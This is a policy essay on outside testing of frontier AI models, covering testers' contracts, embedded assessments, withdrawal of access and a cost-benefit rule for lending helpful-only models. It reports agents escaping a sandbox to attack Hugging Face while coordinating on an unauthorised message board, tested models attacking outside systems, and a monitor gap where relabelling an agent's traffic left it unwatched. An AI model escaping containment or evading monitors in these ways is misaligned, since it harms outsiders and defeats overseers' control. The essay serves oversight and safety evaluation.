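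Cost and delay are the main objections. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that these environments are expensive to run, and want Congress to help pay for a shared one that small laboratories could use. They also note that committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may see genetic data. They therefore call for guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and a neutral decision-maker. AI testers would need much faster decisions, because a summary that spends two weeks in review can't inform a release decision one week away. Someone other than the developer should review the summaries, since the developer might be tempted to treat an embarrassing result as dangerous.

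### What changed after summer 2026

On the day it discovered the July incident, AISI cut off all its users' access to the models under test, according to the legal news site Out-Law. It also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. Cutting off access was a safe response to a problem of unknown size, but it interrupted everyone who was using those models. With named accounts and separate environments, a tester could stop one project and leave the others running.

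AISI then changed how it runs cyber tests. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is tightening how it grants internet access and adding real-time monitoring that can flag or stop actions outside the test. It is also reviewing its test designs so that containment doesn't depend on the model's restraint. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the changes it had made and the work still to do.

Irregular paused the affected tests, notified the outsiders involved and added safeguards to its test environment, according to OpenAI. It also began a white paper on how to contain models during cyber tests. Many testers are small organisations, and a detailed public guide would save each of them from learning the same lessons alone.

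On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside testing. It planned to look at how it identifies riskier tests, agrees on their scope and responds when a tester asks for internet access or fewer safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, passwords, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notice, which are most of the controls in the table above. OpenAI did not set any new rules in the announcement.

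A request for both internet access and reduced safeguards should need special approval, because all the July incidents involved both. The select agent rules require similar approval for some experiments. For example, a laboratory registered for a pathogen needs separate permission to make it resistant to a drug if that could make the disease harder to control. The Federal Select Agent Program received only two requests for restricted experiments in 2024 and approved both, so a rule like this need not delay much work.

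## Contract terms, publication and withdrawal of access

Most of these controls take effect through a contract between the developer and the tester. The contract also sets what the tester may publish and when the developer can end access, which affects how much outsiders can trust the results. A tester who needs the developer's permission to publish may be unable to report an unfavorable finding, and one who fears losing access to the next model may understate it.

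A public record of tests would show readers which reports are missing, but a bare list can also mislead them. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on embedded assessments that readers may take the mere existence of a review as evidence that the company's practices are adequate.

### The terms OpenAI published

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. It calls them illustrative, so a particular tester's agreement may be worded differently.

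Under the first excerpt, a tester may use its work for research, teaching and academic publication, but not commercially. The tester must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before publication.

Confidential information covers nearly everything a pre-release tester produces. It includes any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not publicly released by the proposed publication date, its outputs, and any work the tester created using it. A second excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so a tester would need permission even to tell readers what restrictions it worked under.

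These definitions are especially strict for a helpful-only model. Results from a version that OpenAI later launches stop being "non-public" on launch day, but a helpful-only version never launches, so on a plain reading its outputs stay confidential until OpenAI agrees otherwise. Under a third excerpt, some confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the result is too old to affect a release.

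In practice, OpenAI has let testers publish awkward results. SecureBio has published scores from helpful-only variants and reported the weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds when it decides whether to approve a publication, and it sets no deadline for the decision. If OpenAI already works this way, writing both limits into the contract would require little change.

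Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval, according to Charnock and colleagues. The report does not mark every place where supporting context is missing, so readers can't tell exactly what was left out.

The excerpts also cover court orders. A tester who receives one must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. An American court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could presumably demand a tester's transcripts as well. Answers from a helpful-only model should not end up in a public court file, so both sides benefit from agreeing in advance to seek confidential treatment.

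OpenAI pays testers directly or gives them free use of its models, and it promises that payment never depends on the results. The promise removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, but it doesn't cover future contracts, so OpenAI could pay a tester in full for a critical report and never hire them again.

In September 2026, OpenAI added a set of principles for outside assessors. One gives the company time to fix the problems they find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense when a report describes a working attack on the safeguards. Security researchers have long accepted similar delays, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. There is less reason to wait when the finding is that a model has a dangerous ability, because there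 may be nothing to patch. The tester could publish that conclusion at once and leave out the details that would help an attacker.

### Embedded assessments before November 2026

Assessors embedded in the company see much more than testers who work through an interface. Most of what they see is confidential, so the publication terms matter even more for them.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One was that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic and leave it unmonitored. METR thought this would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure,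 which is a good argument for on-site work. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. METR's public account describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to act.

The second followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes agents using an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days.

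OpenAI first agreed to two days on site, then allowed two more visits, for a total of six days. The extra visits let the investigators clear up questions about earlier drafts. They also asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading and requested a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

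Lack of access to the model was a serious limitation. Transcripts record what a model did, but testing an explanation usually requires changing something and running the model again. AISI did this with Mythos 5 after its own July incident, but the investigators at OpenAI could not.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators were allowed to explain how much the redactions mattered, and they did. Readers therefore know roughly how far to trust the report, although they can't check all the evidence.

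In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team continuing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's internal risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove material that is commercially or security sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed that month with a promise of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators.

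The pledges came as testers were asking for access to more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release.

### OpenAI's November pilots

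On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ. The table compares two of the pilots, using Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the further terms that Apollo posted online, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
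|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, from early December |
| Question | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, snapshots from training, training data, monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
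| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Talking to staff | Free discussion only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance | No rule in the announcement |
| Describing the limits | May explain its conditions and how redactions affect its conclusions | Will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

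METR's pilot covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR can sample snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from the run, and sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitoring systems.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models to help find problems during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The public should not rely on Goodfire as an independent check in the way it might rely on the other three, though Goodfire may do excellent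 work.

In Apollo's pilot with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what a staff member says only if it finds proof elsewhere, such as in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds no other proof and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of a public report. However, Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what it heard in order to use it, and in a small team the company could easily guess who said it.

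Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have very narrow access and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

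Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and approves of the choice of assessors, but says the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this omission as a sign that the company may be backing away from the pledge. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

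OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a mature programme after two months, but OpenAI didn't explain why it promised employee-like access before it knew whether it could provide it.

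Transluce's announcement does not mention helpful-only models. Neither does OpenAI's description of what assessors may receive, which lists snapshots, source code, training data and monitoring systems. A snapshot from early in post-training might refuse less than the finished model, but it would be a poor substitute for a helpful-only model because it would also lack some of the finished model's skill.

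This gap matters less than it may seem, because the pilots study how models behave when nobody has requested anything harmful. Testers also don't need to work inside the company to use a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues list METR and SecureBio among the outsiders who have tested helpful-only or similar variants, and most such tests run over an interface. The danger is that a company could cite its embedded assessors when asked who has tested its model for weapons-related abilities.

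### GovAI's recommendations and the pilots

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper mostly at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and published it in September, two months before the pilots. They focus on the risks of a company's own use of AI, such as using agents to write its code or run its experiments. The table compares their main recommendations with the published terms.

| Recommendation | The pilots |
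|---|---|
| Cover the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and alignment | Alignment and monitoring are covered; limits on agents are not a stated focus |
| Give the same access as staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Transluce has less access than an employee, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Assess continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027; four months for Apollo |
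| Publish detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports from Apollo, a final report from Transluce |
| Leave editorial control with the assessor and define redaction narrowly | Apollo's terms come close; Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can seek to remove any non-public information |
| Provide a route to the board for serious concerns | Transluce can take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

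The pilots' best feature is that Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the board's committee, so OpenAI's management can't keep an unfavourable result from the people who oversee it. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. Outsiders can test a released model in other ways, but usually nobody else can examine an internal one. The Hugging Face attack involved internal models, so under these terms Transluce could find warning signs of a similar attack but not be allowed to tell the public. The board committee would still know, which is a safeguard if the committee acts.

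The short duration is easier to defend. Charnock and colleagues accept that continuous assessment takes more staff than some testers can spare, and that assessors who stay long may grow too close to the people they assess. They suggest asking the assessors' colleagues who work elsewhere to review the findings. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, they would accept repeated reviews that last as long as the questions require, with extra ones after serious incidents. OpenAI could move towards that by letting assessors extend a pilot when they haven't finished a line of inquiry, as it did after Hugging Face.

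The recommendations also call for the company to make a senior employee responsible for responding to a report, then publish which of the report's recommendations it will adopt and give updates on its progress. Testers of helpful-only models would benefit from the same rule. A company that receives evidence of a dangerous ability before release should have to say whether it changed the safeguards, delayed the launch or decided that neither was necessary.

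### Withdrawing access

A company must be able to cut off a tester at once if someone steals a login or a model starts attacking strangers, but it can use the same power to punish a critic. The contract excerpts OpenAI published don't cover how the company may end a tester's access. A company can also leave a tester out of the next round, as Anthropic did with AISI for Mythos 5.1. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a decision was about security, politics or an unwelcome report.

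Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights before work begins, so that a company can't narrow them once an assessment starts to go badly. They also want terms for revoking access when something goes wrong. A contract can do both if it sets separate rules for security cut-offs, penalties for misconduct and decisions not to renew. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| | Security suspension | Ending access for misconduct | Not renewing |
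|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Signs of a stolen login, a leak, or a model acting outside the test | A serious or repeated breach of the contract | A change in testing needs, or a better-qualified tester |
| Notice | None beforehand; written reasons within one working day | Written evidence and five working days to reply | Before the next model is ready, with reasons |
| Scope | Only the affected accounts | The people or the organisation responsible | Future models only |
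| Appeal | Independent review within three working days | Independent review within ten working days | An outside panel reads the reasons |

The contract should not let a company withdraw access because a tester reaches an unfavourable finding, publishes under the agreed procedure, lawfully reports to a government or does disclosed work for a rival developer. A tester that loses access should keep the right to publish what it learned beforehand. Otherwise a company could suppress a report by ending the contract shortly before publication. If the tester has to delete its files, an independent body should first take a sealed copy of the evidence for any disputed finding.

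Suppose a testing group sends the company a critical draft on Monday, and on Tuesday someone uses one of the group's logins from an unexpected country. The company should close that account immediately. By Wednesday it should show the group the time and origin of the login and issue new credentials to members whose accounts are sound. If the company instead closes every account, gives no evidence and asks for the draft back, the group has good reason to suspect retaliation.

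Suspicious timing doesn't prove that a company cut off access in bad faith. If the company spends two weeks of a ten-week engagement reviewing the draft, a genuine alarm that is equally likely to come at any time has a 20% chance of falling in those two weeks. A cut-off during that period should therefore trigger an automatic review, but the reviewer should not presume bad faith.

Appeals also have to be fast. The American pathogen rules keep a rejected scientist barred during an appeal. That may be tolerable over a laboratory career, but a two-day suspension takes up 40% of a tester's five working days. If the alarm turns out to be false, the company should restore the lost days, and it should not cite the shortened test as evidence that the model is safe.

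The company's employees need protection too. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around assessors, or move sensitive conversations to places the assessors can't see. An employee who answers a question within the agreed scope should not face discipline because the answer embarrassed the company. But a company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who passes trade secrets to an outsider without permission. The contract should make that boundary clear to staff before the assessors arrive, and should state that it does not affect any legal right to blow the whistle.

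### Safe harbours

Charnock and colleagues describe a safe harbour in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing within an agreed scope. Organisations have used such promises in cybersecurity for years. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and commit not to sue over it. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies also protect good-faith researchers from account suspension.

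Protection against suspension matters most to independent researchers who test the public product. Their attempts to get past the safeguards look like misuse, and an automated system may close their account before anyone reads an explanation. A company could let them register a project first and have a person review any suspension. The company would still need to stop someone who claimed to be doing research in order to collect instructions for a weapon, so the protection should cover only a stated method and a limited number of dangerous answers.

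For testers who already have a contract, a safe harbour removes a reason to avoid risky but useful tests. The main difficulty is deciding how much it should cover. If the scope is too narrow, testers lose protection when they follow up an unexpected result, which is when they need it most, and if it is too broad, it may excuse carelessness. Quick written approval for changes of plan would help with both problems.

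A developer also can't waive other people's rights. In July 2026, models under test attacked outside systems. A promise from OpenAI or Anthropic not to sue the tester would not have stopped the owners of those systems from suing, or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Even with generous terms from the developer, a tester still needs a closed network, and perhaps insurance.

Even with full legal protection, a researcher who wants to test a closed model without refusals depends almost entirely on the company's decision to supply one.

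## Weighing the benefit against the risk

Even under a good contract, lending out a model that does not refuse carries some risk, so a company needs a way to decide which requests justify it. A simple rule compares the harm a test can be expected to prevent with the harm the access can be expected to cause. Access is worthwhile when

q × B > n × p × H

- q is the chance that the outside test finds something other tests miss and that the finding changes a decision.
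- B is the harm this avoids.
- n is the number of tester-months of access. One tester-month is one person with access for one month.
- p is the chance of serious misuse or a serious leak per tester-month. It includes damage the model does outside the test.
- H is the marginal harm if that happens, leaving out anything the attacker could have done with other tools.

B and H need the same unit, such as lives or dollars. If p counts every lost password, H has to be an average over many harmless leaks, which makes it much smaller than if p counts only serious events.

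Estimating q is easier if it is broken into smaller guesses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability the company should act on, a 25% chance that all the other tests miss it, a 60% chance that the outside test then finds it, and a two-in-three chance that the company acts on the result. Multiplying these gives q = 2%. If the company ignores what testers tell it, q is zero however good the test is.

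Suppose ten testers have access for two months, so n is 20, and B equals H. The two sides balance when p is 0.02 ÷ 20, or 0.1% per tester-month, which is one serious event in about 83 years of access by one person. If B is only a tenth of H, the break-even p falls to 0.01%, or one event in about 830 years.

B can be larger than H because a danger that everyone misses may reach millions of users. B can also be much smaller than H, because the public product still has safeguards and monitoring, while a leaked login to a helpful-only model may have neither.

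Nobody has measured p, but the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 allows a very rough estimate. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group responsible got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor doing evaluation work for Anthropic. If 2,000 people had legitimate access for half a month before the story broke, that is one leak in 1,000 person-months, or 0.1%. With a single event, the true rate could easily be from 0.003% to 0.6%. The group reportedly did no damage, so the rate of serious events may be lower.

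### How the arrangements change the result

The table assumes that B equals H and gives the expected benefit and harm as percentages of H. The values of q and p are guesses about how each arrangement would affect the test.

| Arrangement | q | n | p | Benefit | Harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten testers, two months, over an interface | 2% | 20 | 0.05% | 2% | 1% | +1% |
| The same testers for one month | 1.5% | 10 | 0.05% | 1.5% | 0.5% | +1% |
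| The same testers for one week | 0.2% | 2.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.125% | +0.075% |
| Four testers, two months | 1.6% | 8 | 0.05% | 1.6% | 0.4% | +1.2% |
| Ten testers, two months, on site | 1.5% | 20 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.2% | +1.3% |

Halving the access period halves the risk, but here it also removes a quarter of the benefit, so the company gains nothing overall. Cutting access to a week removes nearly all the benefit. Testers in a hurry often find only obvious problems, as Charnock and colleagues note, and the company has probably found those already.

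Reducing the number of accounts gives a better result in this example because the six people who lose access contributed little to q. On-site work gives the best result because supervision cuts p by four-fifths, although testers lose some time and some of their usual tools.

If B is a tenth of H, no arrangement in the table is worth the risk, but combining two of the controls can still make the test worthwhile. For example, four testers working on site for two months would create an expected harm of 0.08% of H, and with a q of 1.2% the expected benefit would be 0.12% of H.

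A company can also raise q without giving anyone more access. Brundage and colleagues list practical problems that spoil outside tests, such as very low request limits, software faults that appear only after hours of running, and model updates halfway through a test. Some providers switch to a weaker model without notice when their servers are busy. Fixing these problems takes engineering time but adds almost nothing to p or H.

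### Four requests

The table applies the rule to four hypothetical requests. B and H use an arbitrary scale on which serious misuse of a new helpful-only model through an interface scores 100.

| Request | q | B | n | H | Break-even p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute wants to test a new model's cyber capability | 3% | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0.15% | Yes, on a closed network |
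| A small biosecurity group wants two weeks with a new helpful-only model | 1% | 10 | 1.5 | 100 | 0.07% | Yes, for a new kind of test |
| An academic wants a helpful-only version of an old model for a year | 2% | 10 | 36 | 1 | 0.56% | Yes, once open-weight models have caught up |
| A group wants the weights of a new model | 0.5% extra | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.0025% | No |

**The government institute.** This verdict depends on p, the chance of a serious incident per tester-month, which depends mainly on how well the institute contains the model. Suppose AISI's cyber testing had totalled 400 tester-months by July 2026, when its models attacked outsiders over the internet. Counting that as one serious incident gives a p of 0.25%, which is above the break-even. A closed network would have to cut the risk by at least 40% to bring p down to the break-even. It probably would, since the attacks needed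 an internet connection. The estimate also overstates the risk, because it counts the incident as serious even though it caused no real-world harm.

If the test would only confirm a "Critical" rating, q might be 0.5%, and the break-even p would fall to 0.025%.

The biosecurity group wants access for three people for two weeks, which is only 1.5 tester-months, so it can pass even though B is a tenth of H. Whether it does depends on q. If the group plans a realistic laboratory project that the ordinary model refuses, the company should agree. If it plans to repeat multiple-choice questions that the ordinary model answers anyway, q might be 0.1%, and the company should offer the ordinary model instead.

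Two weeks of access is short, but if p is 0.05%, extending it to four weeks would be worthwhile only if that raised q from 1% to more than 1.75%.

**The academic.** The academic and two students have access for a year, which is far more tester-months than in the other cases. B is small because the model was released long ago, and the benefit comes from better methods for testing later models. The request still passes because H is tiny, so H is the number to check. If the old model were still better than any open-weight model at some dangerous task, H might be 20, the break-even p would fall to about 0.03%, and the company should wait.

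The base version of GPT-4 is a partial precedent. A commenter in the online discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, recalls that outsiders could once get it by sending a message. The commenter adds that companies do not give out helpful-only models so freely. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) recommends keeping old versions available to researchers after newer ones appear.

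For the group that wants the weights, the verdict depends on how much they would add to q compared with testing on the developer's servers. They sometimes add something. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that studying a model's internal workings currently requires full access, though another thought that outsiders could study some of its structure without seeing the weights themselves. But H is very large because nobody can recall a stolen copy, and n is larger than it looks because the risk lasts until the group deletes its own copy.

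The company should refuse to share the weights and offer to run the group's code instead. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post, suggests that researchers who study models' internals could send a program for the company to run on the private model, and the company would return the results. Sharing the weights could be reasonable if an important test can't run on the company's machines and the group could protect the weights as well as the company does.

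### If the company tests alone

A company that keeps outsiders away gives up q × B and avoids only the risk that outsiders would have added. Its own employees still use the model, sometimes with fewer protections than the public gets. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think companies have often failed to deploy safeguards internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that outsiders can see little of how companies use models internally, and proposes that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

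Suppose 500 employees can use a helpful-only model for two months, and each has only a 0.01% chance per month of causing a serious incident because the company controls their computers. The expected number of serious incidents is 0.1. Ten outside testers, each with a 0.05% chance per month, would add 0.01 over the same period. If 100 of the employees don't need the model, removing their access would lower the expected number by 0.02, twice what the testers add.

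A reply to *Model access for third-parties* makes a similar argument about letting outsiders retrain models. The writer thinks a company could allow this without raising the actual risk much if the outsiders numbered perhaps a fifth of the employees with access. A commenter on the 2024 post states the idea as a rule: whenever ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too.

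Comparing testers with employees shows how large the added risk is relative to the risk the company already accepts, but not whether it is worth taking. Any group of outsiders would look safe compared with the employees of a company with poor internal security. q × B still has to be large enough to justify the risk the testers add.

### Who argues for what

*Model access for third-parties* makes the most ambitious case for wider access. It calls for "model access parity" between a company's employees and outsiders working to make AI go well. The possible outsiders it lists include METR and AISI, but also forecasters, grant-makers, university laboratories and groups that build defences against cyberattacks. The essay's main claim is that the benefit would go well beyond finding dangers before a release, because these groups would use the models to do their own research faster.

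To support this, the essay cites a forecast in which the best internal model in February 2029 would speed up software research 84-fold, while a model six months older would speed it up only 3.3-fold. According to the essay, these figures probably overstate the gap for outsiders, who would mostly do other kinds of work. The figures also come from a forecast of very rapid progress, so they are a weak basis for decisions about today's models.

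The essay didn't expect safeguards to become a major obstacle for these groups. Several people in the discussion disagreed. One said that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems, and a METR staff member thought that always working under Fable's safeguards would badly affect METR's measurements of AI research ability. *AI labs can boost external safety research* asks companies for helpful-only models and versions with the filters off. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, proposes changes to company policies so that a broader community can take part in testing.

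The difficulty is that n, the number of tester-months, could be large. If 20 organisations each had 25 people using a helpful-only model all year, n would be 6,000. If p, the chance of a serious incident per tester-month, were 0.05%, we would expect three serious incidents a year. Most of the groups on the essay's list don't need a model that helps with weapons, so parity is much easier to defend for models that still refuse in the most dangerous subjects.

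**Narrow access.** Bucknall and Trager want researchers to get only the access their work requires, and more sensitive access to go to those who have earned more trust. A board independent of the company's own research would weigh each project's benefits and drawbacks. Bucknall and Trager also worry that misuse may be particularly hard to prevent once a dangerous ability has spread, which is a claim about H.

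Hurel and colleagues concentrate on p and n by proposing access that expires and covers only what the test needs. Their first recommendation is that security should not get in the way of "safety-critical evaluation", and they don't treat it as a reason to refuse access.

Apollo Research also wants few testers, but with access equivalent to an employee's. It thinks testing only the finished model leaves q too low. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot there. Researchers at the safety group Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

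People disagree about p partly because they are considering different conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that secure testing systems can allow more meaningful scrutiny with little loss of security, but it finds a gap between the systems that are possible and the ones companies have built. Supporters of wider access can therefore be right about what p could be with better systems, even though the cautious side is right about its current value.

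**No access.** Nobody appears to have published a full defence of this position. The strongest version comes from a commenter on the 2024 post, who quotes someone at a leading AI company as saying that outside evaluators "are very slow" and that the company is "far better at eliciting capabilities". If that is true, q is close to zero and even a small risk is too much.

There is some support for a low q. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes open questions about the state of the science and the independence of the testers. Anthropic said working with METR had required significant support from its own scientists and engineers. But a commenter familiar with that work attributed this to changing systems and staff, and thought sharing a model should be easy once the set-up was in place.

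The argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. SecureBio has since reported weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, and METR found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had missed. A company may be better than outsiders at drawing out its model's abilities and still miss problems that they can find. Even in 2024, not every company rejected outside testers. Google DeepMind gave outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off.

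### Where the rule breaks down

The inputs are guesses, and small changes in several of them can reverse the answer. In the original case of 20 tester-months with B equal to H, if q could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5% and p from 0.01% to 0.5%, the benefit could be anywhere from a twentieth of the risk to 25 times the risk. The rule is therefore more useful for finding which input matters most than for deciding a request by itself. Two people who disagree about a request can each write down their inputs and see where they differ.

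The company that estimates the benefits and risks also has its own interests. A leak from a tester would embarrass it immediately, while the public might never learn about a danger that testers would have found with access. The estimates should count harm to everyone, so someone outside the company should review them.

Averages are a less reliable guide when the harm could be catastrophic. A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths averages 100 deaths, but few people would treat it like an accident that is certain to kill 100. A company could respond by capping the total n × p for its most dangerous models, however large the expected benefit. But refusing a test can also lead to catastrophe, if everyone misses a danger in a model that millions of people use. A company that gives catastrophes extra weight in H must therefore do the same in B, so this caution doesn't automatically favour keeping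 testers out.

The rule also treats each request separately, but leaks at different companies may share a cause. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mythos Preview case to a breach at Mercor, a contractor to AI companies, and traces that breach to one at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models. LiteLLM had allegedly relied on false security credentials from one of its suppliers.

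Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of a leak in a given year. If the leaks are independent, there is about a 5% chance of at least one and almost no chance of all five. If the risk comes entirely from a supplier they all share, there is a 1% chance that all five leak at once. The average number of leaks is 0.05 in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer, but five leaks at once could overwhelm the people responding. Before approving a tester, a company should ask which suppliers that tester shares with others who have access.
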